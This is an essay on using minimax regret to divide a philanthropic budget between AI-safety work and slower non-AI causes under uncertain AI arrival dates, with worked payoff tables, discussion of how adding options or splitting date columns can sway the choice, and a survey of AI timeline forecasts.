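Constant returns are a fair assumption for a donor whose gift is small compared with the field it goes to. A large funder uses up the best projects first, so its returns diminish. Suppose the payoff from each option grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the budget does half as much good as all of it. If a is the share spent on AI work, the budget yields 140√a + 60√(1 − a) if AI arrives in 2030 and 30√a + 90√(1 − a) if it arrives in 2070.

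With diminishing returns, 140 and 90 are no longer the best payoffs the funder could get, so regret can't be calculated by subtracting from them. A mixture can now beat the better option within a scenario, which is impossible with constant returns, because the first dollars in the weaker option do more good than the last dollars in the stronger one. Even a funder who knew that AI would arrive in 2030 would give L 16% of the money.

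If a is the share of the budget spent on AI work and the payoff is x√a + y√(1 − a), the best share is a = x² / (x² + y²), which gives a payoff of √(x² + y²). In the 2030 column, the best share is 84% and the payoff is √(140² + 60²) = 152.3. In the 2070 column, the best share is 10% and the payoff is √(30² + 90²) = 94.9. Regret relative to these best payoffs is equal in the two columns when the AI share is about 51%.

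| | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 140 | 30 | 64.9 |
| All to L | 60 | 90 | 92.3 |
| 51% to A | 141.9 | 84.5 | 10.4 |

A funder who forgot to recalculate would find a regret of −1.9 for the 51% split in 2030. A negative regret always means that the table has the wrong best payoff. The mistake would also distort the decision, because equalising the false regrets leads to an AI share of 43.5%, with an apparent worst regret of 2.6 and a true one of 14.9.

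The worst regret falls from 34.3 to 10.4, but only part of that drop comes from hedging. Diminishing returns make it worth spreading money whatever the date, and a funder maximizing expected value at even odds now gives A 56% of the budget instead of all of it. The choice of rule therefore matters much less here than the shape of the returns.

*The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture* (Manski 2009) shows that minimax regret still divides a population in a large class of problems where welfare is nonlinear. How evenly it divides depends on the curve. The square root is convenient and fairly steep. If payoffs grow with the share to the power of three quarters, the AI share is about 53% and the worst regret is about 20. Zachary proved that, under returns like these, two dates still determine the split when the table has more than two.

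### Spending half before 2030 and half afterwards

Few funders spend everything at once. Suppose a funder spends half of its budget before 2030 and half afterwards, and the second half achieves nothing if transformative AI has already arrived. With constant returns, half the budget is worth 70 in the early scenario and 15 in the late one if spent on A, and 30 and 45 respectively if spent on L.

| Plan | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2070 | Worst regret |
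|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 70 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| L throughout | 30 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A, then L | 70 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A then L has the smallest worst regret of the three. The money goes to A while early arrival is still possible, then to L once 2030 has passed and only the late scenario remains. L then A yields 30 and 60, and there is no reason to choose it because A then L does at least as well in both scenarios.

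The funder can improve on this by dividing the first half. If a fraction f of it goes to A and all the later money goes to L, the regret is 40(1 − f) for 2030 and 30f for 2070. The two regrets are equal when f = 40/70, again 57%, and the worst regret falls to 17.1. If AI does not arrive by 2030, A will end up with 29% of the whole budget and L with the rest, assuming L still has room for the money by then.

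The best payoff in the 2030 column has dropped from 140 to 70, because half of the budget is still unspent when AI arrives. That half adds no regret to any plan, because all three leave the same amount unspent and the loss cancels, as the 100 units of unavoidable damage did earlier.

People disagree about whether money left over at that point would be useless. ScienceMon (2025), a global health donor, argued in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that a donor would not be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence arrives soon and goes horribly, and that few people would need help if it goes wonderfully. In a reply, Tristan Cook also guessed that capital would stop being useful. CalebMaresca thought it might become more useful, since AI that replaces most human labour could bring high returns to savings while billions of people are out of work. The answer does not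 change how the three plans above compare, because the unspent half would be worth the same under each.

The answer matters a great deal for the separate decision of how fast to spend. The two-stage plan's lower regret, 17.1 compared with 34.3 for a budget spent all at once, does not show that it is safer, because the two figures are measured against different best payoffs. If AI arrives in 2030, the two-stage plan achieves 52.9 units, and the same 57% split spent at once achieves 105.7. For a funder who was free to spend everything before 2030, the best early payoff would be 140, and the two-stage plan would have a regret of 87.1.

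These payoffs give no reason to hold money back. A dollar that L receives early does as much good if AI arrives in 2070 as a dollar it receives late, and it also does some good if AI arrives in 2030. Revising the division is worthwhile when money comes in gradually or when good projects cannot absorb it faster. A funder who delays spending just to be able to revise loses the early payoffs.

A planner can reapply the rule each period using what they know by then, which Manski calls adaptive minimax regret. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009), he illustrates it with a school district considering a summer programme before high school. Under the existing curriculum, students complete 2.7 years of high school on average. With the programme, the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so the district starts by enrolling (4 − 2.7) / 4 = 32.5%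 of students. After a year, 90% of the enrolled students have passed their first grade, so the programme's average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group rises to 40%. The share rises to 50% and then 70% as more results come in, and reaches 100% in the fourth year, when the district knows that the programme's average is 3.1.

The district learns by dividing its students, but a funder learns whether AI has arrived by waiting, whatever share of the budget goes to AI. Funding both options may show the funder which grantees are competent, but not when AI will arrive. This removes learning as one of Manski's two arguments for dividing, but leaves the other, which is protection against a large mistake.

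Reapplying the rule without looking ahead works well in the two-stage example only because returns are constant. If payoffs grow with the square root of the total that each option receives over both stages, the funder should plan the first half of the budget with the second in mind. Spending on L can catch up after 2030 but spending on A cannot, so the AI share of the first half rises to about 62%, compared with 51% for a budget spent all at once. The worst regret is then about 3.5. A funder who expects to revise the division should therefore shift the early money somewhat towards the option whose funding cannot be delayed.

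### Whose budget the table describes

Manski imagines a fatal disease called x-pox with two treatments. One of them works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is deadly. A patient has to pick one and either lives or dies, but a health agency can diversify by giving each treatment to half the community, which guarantees that half survives. Charitable giving is similar when each donor supports a single cause, since the total may still be well divided among causes.

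How to divide the budget in the table depends on whether it belongs to one donor or to everyone who funds this kind of work. Suppose a donor supplies a tenth of a community's money and wants the community's AI share to be as close as possible to 57%. If the other donors give 40% of their money to A, this donor should give everything to A, which brings the community's share only to 46%. If the others give 70% to A, this donor should give everything to L. A small donor who reasons this way will nearly always back one cause.

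A donor who applies the rule only to their own giving reaches a different answer. With constant returns, other people's giving adds the same amount to every row of the donor's table, so it cancels out and the donor divides the money 57 to 43 whatever others give. This seems the more consistent use of regret, because the case for ignoring damage the funder cannot affect applies equally to other people's grants.

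Diminishing returns are a better reason to look at the community's giving. If others have neglected A, the next dollar there achieves more. On the square-root curve, an extra dollar for A is worth 140 / (2√a), where a is now the community's AI share, and the other payoffs follow the same pattern. These marginal payoffs lead a small donor to favor the cause the community underfunds while still giving to both. The donor's AI share is about 68% in a community that gives 40% to A, and about 31% in one that gives 70%.

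In his Forethought essay, Ord says governments, civil society and academics should do more to hedge against early arrival. He thinks people already working on making the AI transition go well hedge strongly, and may even be betting on an early date, though he is unsure because nobody can easily see their whole portfolio. To correct the imbalance, a donor who counts the whole world's spending would then lean towards early arrival, while one who counts only the AI field's spending would lean towards later arrival.

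The second half of this advice does not apply directly to a choice between A and L, because Ord is comparing AI work that produces results soon with AI work that takes years, such as building up the field of AI governance. If he is right, someone who funds only AI work should fund more of the slower AI projects, which is not the same as giving to L. Some people in the field also doubt that it hedges too much. They point out that a lot of research on AI problems other than making systems do what their developers intend implicitly assumes there will be decades to use the results.

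Ord describes hedging as shifting towards early arrival somewhat more than its probability would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. In a regret table, poor preparation belongs in the payoffs. If A's 140 already reflects how much a dollar can do in an unprepared world, a funder who also adds a few points to the AI share for that reason counts the lack of preparation twice.

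### Projects that cannot be divided

The calculated split assumes that a funder can buy any amount of either option. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, finds that minimizing maximum regret always means dividing when it is unclear which policy is better, except where large fixed costs or moral duties rule division out.

Funders often face fixed costs. An institute that needs a building and a permanent staff, for example, cannot open with whatever happens to be left over. Suppose returns are again constant, except that L achieves nothing below some minimum share of the budget. A minimum of up to 43% changes nothing, because the calculated split already gives L that much. A minimum between 43% and 75% raises L's share to that minimum. At 60%, for example, the worst regret is 48, compared with 60 if L gets nothing. Above 75%, the worst regret of funding L exceeds 60, so the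 whole budget goes to A.

A funder who can afford only one project could draw lots, with a 57% chance of choosing A. The average regret over the draw is 34.3 in both scenarios, the same as for a divided budget, and Manski treats the two as equivalent on that measure. That average offers little reassurance to a single funder, who could still face the full regret of 60 or 80 after the draw. Drawing lots would make more sense for many similar funders who drew separately, since close to 57% of their combined giving would go to A.

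Moral duties matter more when a planner divides people than when a planner divides money. In Manski's data on young offenders in Utah, the worst regret, measured in the share who do not offend again, is 0.45 for confining all of them and 0.55 for confining none. By his formula, confining 55% would lower the worst regret to about 0.25. But a judge who confined one offender and released another with an identical record would violate most people's idea of equal treatment. Grants to different causes seldom raise that objection.

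The formula also fails if the two options affect each other. Safety work that prevents a catastrophe raises the survival fraction of whatever L has built, so the payoff of a mixture may be higher than the weighted average of the two options' payoffs. Manski gives climate policy as an extreme case. A government could set different emissions rules for different firms, but everyone would still live with the same climate.

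When a project cannot be divided, revising decisions later can give some of the same protection against regret. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans Great Britain's electricity grid, cannot build a fraction of a power line. NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) describes a "single year" version of least worst regret that makes recommendations for the next year only. In its worked example, each of two grid projects can either go ahead for its earliest possible date or proceed more slowly. The worst regret is £153 million if both go ahead for their earliest dates, and £102 million or £51 million if just one does, depending on which. If both proceed slowly, the worst regret is £15 million, which occurs when the second project turns out to be unnecessary and NESO cancels it.

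## Deciding which options go into the table

The results so far, A for an undivided budget and an AI share of 57% for a divided one, come from a table with only two options. A real funder has many other options, and adding one to the table can change the result even if that option gets no money.

### A fund that changes the choice without winning

Suppose the funder could also invest the budget and spend it later (option S). S achieves 45 units if transformative AI arrives in 2030, before the money has had much time to grow or be spent, and 130 if it arrives in 2070. These figures, like the others, are illustrative.

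| | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2070 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| L | 60 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| S | 45 | 130 | 95 | 0 | 95 |

Adding S to the table changes the minimax regret choice from A to L, even though the payoffs of A and L stay the same and S gets no money.

The switch comes from the 2070 column, where S raises the best payoff from 90 to 130 and so adds 40 to the regret of both A and L. A's worst regret was already in that column, so it rises from 60 to 100. L's worst regret is in the 2030 column, where S doesn't change the best payoff, so it stays at 80.

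L's win is odd, because L loses to each of the other options when the menu has only two.

| Menu | Worst regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and L | A 60, L 80 | A |
| A and S | A 100, S 95 | S |
| L and S | L 40, S 15 | S |
| A, L and S | A 100, L 80, S 95 | L |

S easily beats L in a direct comparison because, without A, the best payoff in 2030 is 60, and S falls only 15 short of it. With A in the table, S falls 95 short. L wins the full table because including A raises S's regret in the early scenario, and including S raises A's regret in the late one. A board that narrowed its list by comparing two options at a time would end up with S, regardless of the order.

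Expected value has no such problem. At even odds it ranks S first with 87.5, then A with 85 and L with 75, and removing any one of them leaves the order of the other two alone. (No probability of early arrival would put L first.)

The late payoff of S is probably the hardest number in the table to estimate, because it depends on forty years of investment returns and on what money can still achieve by then. The funder chooses A if this payoff is below 110, L if it is between 110 and 185, and S only if it is above 185. Revising the estimate from 105 to 115 would therefore move the whole budget from A to L.

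### Three options and a divided budget

L gets the whole budget when the funder must choose a single option, but nothing when the funder can divide the money and returns are constant. The smallest worst regret then comes from giving 49% to A and 51% to S, which leaves a regret of 48.7 in both scenarios. L gets nothing because putting 16% of the budget into A and 84% into S achieves 60 units in the 2030 scenario, the same as L, and 114 in the 2070 scenario, where L achieves 90.

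The worst regret of 48.7 is higher than the 34.3 for A and L alone, but the two figures are measured against different best payoffs, as with the two-stage plan. The new split yields 81.3 units in 2070. The old split of 57% to A and 43% to L yields only 55.7, which is 74.3 less than S would have yielded.

An option that receives no money can still affect how a divided budget is split. If S is replaced with X, a slower programme outside AI that achieves 40 units in 2030 and 100 in 2070, an undivided budget still goes to A, because the worst regrets are 70 for A, 80 for L and 100 for X. A divided budget gives nothing to X, but the AI share falls from 57% to 50%.

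With an AI share of a and the rest going to L, the 2030 regret is still 80(1 − a). The best payoff in 2070 is now X's 100 instead of L's 90, so the 2070 regret is 100 − 30a − 90(1 − a) = 10 + 60a. The two are equal when

80(1 − a) = 10 + 60a, which gives a = 70/140 = 50%.

The worst regret is then 40. Moving money from L to X would not help. A mixture of 20% A and 80% X matches L's payoff of 60 in 2030 but yields 86 in 2070, 4 less than L.

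Adding X to the table moves about 7% of the budget from A to L, even though X itself gets no money. Each unit that X adds to the best late payoff lowers the AI share by about 0.7 percentage points, until X's late payoff reaches 105. Above that, X replaces L completely and the AI share jumps from 46% back to 57%. So even a divided budget can change abruptly when there are more than two options.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

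Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that adding or removing an unchosen option does not change the choice among the others. Minimax regret violates it in both examples. The condition is appealing because if a board voted to fund A, heard about S, decided against S, and then moved the grant from A to L, A's applicants could fairly object that nothing about their project had changed.

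Doubts about this began almost as soon as Savage published his rule. The statistician Herman Chernoff set out some conditions that any rational decision rule should satisfy in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took the axioms for his own rule from that paper in 1951. Chernoff found that with a finite number of states, only one rule met his conditions, the rule that treats all states as equally likely. He disliked this result and did not publish it until 1954. Part of the independence condition is still named after him, though many people call it Sen's α. It requires that an option chosen from a long menu also be chosen from any shorter menu that includes it. L fails this test because it wins against A and S together but loses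 to A alone.

In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared the competing rules axiom by axiom. He called the independence condition "row adjunction" because a new option adds a row to the table. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) reworked his results in a way that shows what a funder gives up with each rule. They start from axioms that maximin and minimax regret share, such as treating all states alike and preferring an option that is better in every state. Two further conditions separate the rules, one about the menu of options and the other about risks the decision-maker cannot avoid.

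Maximin satisfies the full menu condition, so adding S or X could never change its ranking of A and L. But an unavoidable risk is certain to leave that ranking unchanged only if the risk is the same in every state. Minimax regret's ranking also stays the same when unavoidable risks differ between states, which is closely related to why damage of 100 units in 2030 left the regrets unchanged. This property makes minimax regret attractive for a decision about AI, but the rule satisfies only a weaker menu condition. A new option leaves the ranking unchanged if it is never better than all the existing ones in any state, but other new options can change it.

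Any other way of combining the regrets that avoids this must bring in probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. In the proof, they change the third option so that the regrets of the other two rise by the same amount in one scenario. Independence requires the order of those two to stay the same. Repeating this step in every scenario shows that sets of equally good regrets must lie on parallel straight lines (or planes, with more than two scenarios), and the slope of the lines gives the probabilities.

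### Steering the choice with an extra option

Anyone who can add options to the table can strongly influence which one it favours. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, adding a suitable extra option can always make the original the minimax-regret choice.

The extra option has to be far better than every existing option in the scenario where the favored option leads, and very bad in all the others. Every existing option then has its largest regret in the first scenario, and the favored option's is the smallest because it was the best of them there. The extra option doesn't win because its own regret in the other scenarios is even larger.

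This is easy to do with the funder's table.

| Extra option | Worst regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 100, L 80, S 95 | L |
| 240 in 2030, 0 in 2070 | A 100, L 180, S 195, extra 130 | A |
| 0 in 2030, 230 in 2070 | A 200, L 140, S 100, extra 140 | S |

Supporters of A could propose a crash programme on AI safety that would achieve 240 units by 2030 and nothing if AI came later. They would only have to persuade the funder to put it in the table with those figures, not to pay for it. Supporters of L could achieve their aim more discreetly by getting S listed with a late payoff between 110 and 185. The funder would probably check that figure less carefully than the figures for A and L, because nobody expects S to receive the money.

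This can all happen without dishonesty, because people who know one field well will think of more projects in it and tend to be optimistic about them. Anderson and Zachary focus mainly on firms that propose infrastructure projects to a public planner and stand to win contracts. Charities have a similar, though perhaps weaker, interest in the result.

Anderson and Zachary give an example in which one project's application decides whether an unrelated project gets funded. A planner can fund any combination of three projects. The projects do not affect each other, so their savings add up.

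| Saving | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 0 | −3 | 2 |

If only P and Q apply, the planner funds both, with a worst regret of 1. If R also applies, the planner funds only Q, with a worst regret of 2. P loses its funding, even though R isn't funded, because Q and R together would save 4 in scenario 3, where the best possible saving without R was 2. P and Q together save only 1 there, so their regret rises from 1 to 3. A competitor who wanted to stop P could therefore submit R with no hope or intention of winning.

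Minimax regret can also produce circular preferences. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios in which decision y beats x, z beats y, and x beats z. The same pattern appears if options F, G and H have payoffs of (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) over three arrival dates. F beats G with a worst regret of 1 against 2, and G beats H and H beats F by the same margin. If a board compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of comparison chooses the winner. This cannot happen with only two arrival dates, because the option with the larger total payoff then wins every comparison of two options.

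To make gaming harder, Anderson and Zachary suggest median regret, which measures each option's shortfall from the median payoff in a scenario instead of the best. A single option with a very large payoff hardly moves the median. In the table with A, L and S, the median late payoff is L's 90, and it would still be 90 if supporters of S claimed a late payoff of 1,300 instead of 130. They can win the whole budget under ordinary regret by claiming more than 185. Under median regret, L wins whatever they claim, because L never falls below the median and S falls 15 short of it in 2030.

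Median regret has a different weakness when there are few options, because listing one of them twice can change the winner. With only A and L, the medians are halfway between their payoffs, at 100 and 60, and A wins with a worst shortfall of 30 against L's 40. If L's supporters list it twice under slightly different names, the medians become L's own payoffs, and L wins with a worst shortfall of 0 against A's 60. Duplicates don't affect ordinary regret. Under median regret, a project that isn't funded can also still affect whether others are. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner using median regret funds nothing when three projects apply, but funds two of them if the third withdraws. Median regret seems better suited to a planner with a long list of competing bids than to a funder whose table has three rows.

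### Measuring a loss against what was possible

Defenders of regret can say that the menu ought to matter. If the funder really could have chosen S, choosing A leaves 100 units of good undone when AI arrives in 2070. The table with two options put this loss at 60 because it left out S, the best option in that case. On this view, discovering S shows that A was a bigger gamble than it had seemed.

This explains why A's regret should rise. It is less obvious why the funder should then prefer L to A, because S raises L's late regret by the same 40. The preference is easiest to defend for the board whose two trustees are certain of different dates. When S joins the menu, the 2070 trustee stops wanting L and wants S. Funding A now gives that trustee 100 units of regret, and funding S gives the 2030 trustee 95. Funding L gives the 2070 trustee 40 and the 2030 trustee 80. Both trustees rank L second,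 so it is a sensible compromise even though neither would choose it alone. The defence is weaker for a single funder who is unsure of the date, because that funder has nobody to compromise with.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning that a person has no settled probabilities. Someone who maximised expected value with fixed probabilities would never violate independence. This makes menu dependence part of deciding without probabilities, but it does not show that the resulting choices are good.

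Stoye also gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. According to Anderson and Zachary's summary, two of them replace the full independence condition. Under one, if each option has the same outcome in every scenario, adding an option cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. The other is essentially Milnor's weaker menu condition, which covers new options that do not beat the best existing option in any scenario.

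The second axiom protects the funder from the common sales trick of adding a poor option to make another look better. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which 106 people could keep $6 or exchange it for a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When the experimenters also offered an unattractive pen to 115 others, 46% took the good pen and 2% took the unattractive one. Minimax regret doesn't respond to such decoys, because an option that is worse than another in every scenario never has the best payoff, so adding it doesn't change the regret of the other options.

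With constant returns, the funder can therefore list any number of mediocre options without harm. Only an option with the highest payoff in at least one column can change the regrets of the others, and S and X both have the highest payoff in 2070. A table with two arrival dates has at most two such options, apart from ties, so a funder can afford to examine them closely. (On the square-root curve, every option with a positive payoff receives some money, so each one affects the division.)

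The defence works only if the funder could have chosen S. Otherwise, the extra 40 units of regret measure a loss that no decision could have avoided, and they should not influence the choice, just as the 100 units of unavoidable damage did not.

### Options the funder has already passed up

An option may close between the time a funder makes a plan and the time the funder carries it out. Suppose the funder considers A, L and S and decides on L, but the investment fund closes to new money before the funder has paid any grants. What A and L would achieve has not changed. If the funder deletes S from the table, A has the smaller worst regret, 60 against 80, and the grant should go to A instead. If S stays in the table as a record of what the funder could have done, L still has the smaller worst regret, 80 against 100.

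Halpern and Leung (2016) ask in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* whether such forgone options should stay on the menu. In their example, a student has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be hard or easy. The following payoffs satisfy the conditions they set.

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 5 | 0 |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 |
| Play both days | 1 | 4 |

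On the first day, the worst regrets are 4 for studying both days, 3 for playing and then studying, and 4 for playing both days. So the student plays, intending to study the next day. By the second day it is too late to study both days. If she drops that plan from the menu, the best payoff in a hard exam is only 2. Studying then has a worst regret of 2 and playing 1, so she plays again. If she keeps that plan on the menu, studying has a worst regret of 3 and playing 4, so she studies as she intended.

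Halpern and Leung prove that reversals like this never happen if the menu stays the same, including forgone options, and the person learns nothing new. New information can still cause reversals. In a variant where the student gives different weights to two sets of probabilities and finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard, she abandons her plan whichever answer she gets. A funder who waits to see if AI arrives by 2030 also learns something, so a fixed menu does not guarantee that the funder will follow the original plan.

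Many decision theorists think it is irrational to care about options that are no longer available, and would compare only those that remain. A shorter list of options is also easier to work with. Halpern and Leung mention a compromise in which forgone options count for less the longer they have been unavailable.

Whether a funder should keep S in the table once it is no longer possible probably depends on whether the decision is new. While carrying out an existing plan, the funder should keep S, since abandoning L halfway because an unrelated fund has closed would waste the work already done. The funder should remove S when planning the next budget. The funder should set this rule in advance, because otherwise supporters of A who lost the vote could reopen the decision by getting S withdrawn.

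### Drawing up the menu

The funder should list only options open to it at its scale. A small donor cannot found a research institute, and a foundation that has to spend its income every year cannot choose S. The table also should not include what a government could do with its own money. Scale matters because the payoffs are for the whole budget. If the investment fund could accept only half of the money and the other half went to L, the result in 2070 would be 65 + 45 = 110 units. Entering 130 would exaggerate what the funder could have achieved. With 110 as the best late payoff, A and L would tie at 80.

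The menu should also be final before anyone estimates payoffs. Someone who has seen the estimates can work out which added option would change the choice, just as the limits of 110 and 185 show what payoffs S would need. If a good option turns up late, the funder should consider it but report the result both with and without it. People with no stake in the outcome should estimate payoffs for the options that have the highest payoff in a column, including those nobody expects to fund.

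Choices that draw on the same budget belong in the same table. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects. Funding a project leads to a regret of 3 in one scenario, and not funding it leads to a regret of 4 in another. Two programme officers with separate tables would each fund their project, because its worst regret is lower if it goes ahead. In a joint table, the worst regret is 8 for funding neither project, 6 for both and 4 for one, so the best choice is to fund only one.

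After getting a result, the funder should recalculate it without each unfunded option in turn. In the undivided table with A, L and S, the choice is L, but it becomes S without A and A without S. A choice that changes whichever unfunded option the funder removes is a poor basis for committing a whole budget. Dividing the budget gives a more stable result on the same menu, because removing L doesn't change the split between A and S. On the menu with X, removing X moves the AI share from 50% back to 57%. Choosing the wrong one of these two shares would raise the worst regret by less than 6 units on either menu, so a funder who cannot decide whether X is a real option can choose any share between them with little added regret.

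## Choosing which arrival dates go into the table

The columns of a regret table need as much care as the rows. The example uses 2030 and 2070, but a funder could defend many other pairs of dates, and some would reverse the choice between A and L.

### What the forecasts allow

Ord's Forethought essay brings together several forecasts, most of them for different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
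|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (in early 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work | median 2032 |
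| Toby Ord | AI that doubles the rate of progress and could take over if misaligned | median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | full automation of remote work | median 2045 |

Only Ord's event matches the definition of transformative AI used in the table. An AI system could outdo top experts for some years before it doubled the rate of technological progress, so a funder who relies on Kokotajlo's forecast should probably add a little time to it before using it as a column.

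The medians don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the system will exist by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast implies a 28% chance that it arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord also cites leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, each with an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

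Forecasts also change quickly. Over five years, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. A funder should expect to redraw the table every year or two.

On these forecasts, 2030 and 2070 are still reasonable columns. Kokotajlo's median is 2030. His interval ends about twenty years before 2070, but Ord's extends well beyond it. Ord argues against a narrow range of dates because it leaves very little chance that equally well-informed people who disagree are right. That is a good reason to keep both an early and a late column, but not to prefer 2030 to 2032 or 2070 to 2090. The table also has no column near Ord's median of 2038.

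A difference of a few years in arrival date can change the payoffs a lot. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same president, companies and main technologies as today. By 2035, a burst bubble may have wiped out the leading AI companies, and China may have pulled ahead in chips. A column labelled "2030" therefore covers years in which the same grant could do very different amounts of good.

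### Splitting a column in two

Suppose the funder replaces 2030 with 2028 and 2032, and 2070 with 2050 and 2090. The payoffs below are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

| | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 | 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 80 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| L's payoff | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| A's regret | 0 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| L's regret | 20 | 140 | 0 | 0 |

A achieves less by 2028 because there is little time to hire people and finish the work. L's payoffs come from the same formula as before, with a survival fraction of 1/3. Each pair of payoffs averages to the old figure. For example, A's 80 and 200 average to 140, and L's 60 and 120 average to 90. The funder's opinion of A and L has not changed, but the result depends on which columns the funder splits.

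| Dates in the table | A's worst regret | L's worst regret | Choice | AI share if divided | Worst regret if divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2070 | 60 | 80 | A | 57% | 34.3 |
| 2030, 2050, 2090 | 110 | 80 | L | 42% | 46.3 |
| 2028, 2032, 2070 | 60 | 140 | A | 70% | 42.0 |
| 2028, 2032, 2050, 2090 | 110 | 140 | A | 56% | 61.6 |

Splitting only the late column moves an undivided budget from A to L. L's lead over A in 2070 was 60, the average of a lead of 10 in 2050 and 110 in 2090. Minimax regret depends only on the larger lead, so A's worst regret rises from 60 to 110. L's worst regret stays at 80 because it comes from the early column, which is still a single average. When the funder splits the early column as well, L's worst regret rises to 140 for the same reason, and the budget moves back to A.

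A supporter of L could therefore win the budget without disputing any estimates, by asking for a more careful treatment of late arrival. That request sounds reasonable and would probably attract less suspicion than a proposal to add an option that nobody intends to fund. Expected value doesn't have this problem if the two new dates share the weight of the old one.

Duplicating a column doesn't change the minimax regret choice, because the largest regret in each row stays the same. This is an advantage over a rule that gives every column equal weight. If someone listed 2070 twice, equal weights would give A an average of 66.7 and L an average of 80, and the choice would switch to L. Describing a date in more detail can still change the minimax regret choice.

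### Why more detail raises the worst regret

Splitting an averaged column can raise an option's worst regret or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Let column s be the average of columns s₁ and s₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. For any option a,

R(a, s) = max over b of [w₁u(b, s₁) + w₂u(b, s₂)] − [w₁u(a, s₁) + w₂u(a, s₂)]

≤ w₁R(a, s₁) + w₂R(a, s₂) ≤ the larger of R(a, s₁) and R(a, s₂).

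The first inequality holds because the averaged column compares a with one option b for both dates, while the split columns allow a different best option for each date, which can't make the best payoffs smaller. The second holds because an average is never larger than the largest number being averaged.

In the example, the first inequality is an equality because A is the better option in both early years and L is at least as good in both late ones. It would be strict if A were better in one year of a column and L were better in the other. If A achieved only 40 by 2028 and 240 by 2032, its average would still be 140 and its regret in a 2030 column would still be zero. But splitting that column into 2028 and 2032 would give A a regret of 20 in 2028, because L would achieve 60 by then.

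The inequality holds because regret compares the funder with someone who knows which column will come true. In the original table, that person knows only whether AI arrives early or late. After the split, she knows whether it arrives in 2028 or 2032, so she can do at least as well as before, and the funder's regret is at least as large. Further splits, by month or by which company gets there first, would give her still more information.

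Worst regrets are not comparable between tables with different columns or different menus. The worst regret rises from 34.3 in the two-column table to 61.6 in the four-column table, although the recommended plan is practically the same.

Averaging payoffs within a column requires probabilities, so a funder who adopts minimax regret to avoid assigning them may assign some without noticing. A's payoff of 140 is the average if 2028 and 2032 are equally likely, given that AI arrives early. If 2032 were three times as likely as 2028, the average would be (80 + 3 × 200) / 4 = 170, and L's regret would be 110. The AI share would then be 110/170, or 65%.

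In *Decision making for future energy systems*, Dent, French and Zachary advised Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, to specify each scenario well enough that probabilities can describe whatever is uncertain within it. Anything that nobody can put a probability on should be handled with separate scenarios. For instance, they would average over the weather in a given winter but write separate scenarios for different government policies.

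It is harder to decide which arrival dates to average together and which to put in separate columns. Kokotajlo's distribution gives odds for 2028 against 2032 and for 2030 against 2070. A funder who trusts the first comparison but not the second needs a reason. A board might have one if its members roughly agree on how likely each date in the next ten years is, assuming early arrival, but disagree completely about whether arrival will be early. The board can then average over the dates in the early column without hiding a dispute. If the members also disagree about 2028 and 2032, those dates should be separate columns.

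### Two dates decide how to divide the money

Even if a table includes many dates, most of them usually have no effect on the AI share it recommends. When each date's regret is plotted against the AI share, the line slopes down for dates when A does better and up for dates when L does better. The worst regret at any share is the height of the highest line there. This worst regret is smallest where a falling line crosses a rising one, so the dates for those two lines determine the recommended share.

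Zachary proved that this holds generally when there is one quantity to choose and the costs are convex. For a funder, convexity means that returns to each option are constant or diminishing. If every curve that reached the maximum at the best share were rising there, a slightly smaller share would lower them all, so that share would not be the best. By the same argument, they cannot all be falling. At least one must therefore be rising and at least one falling, unless a single date has its own lowest regret at exactly that share.

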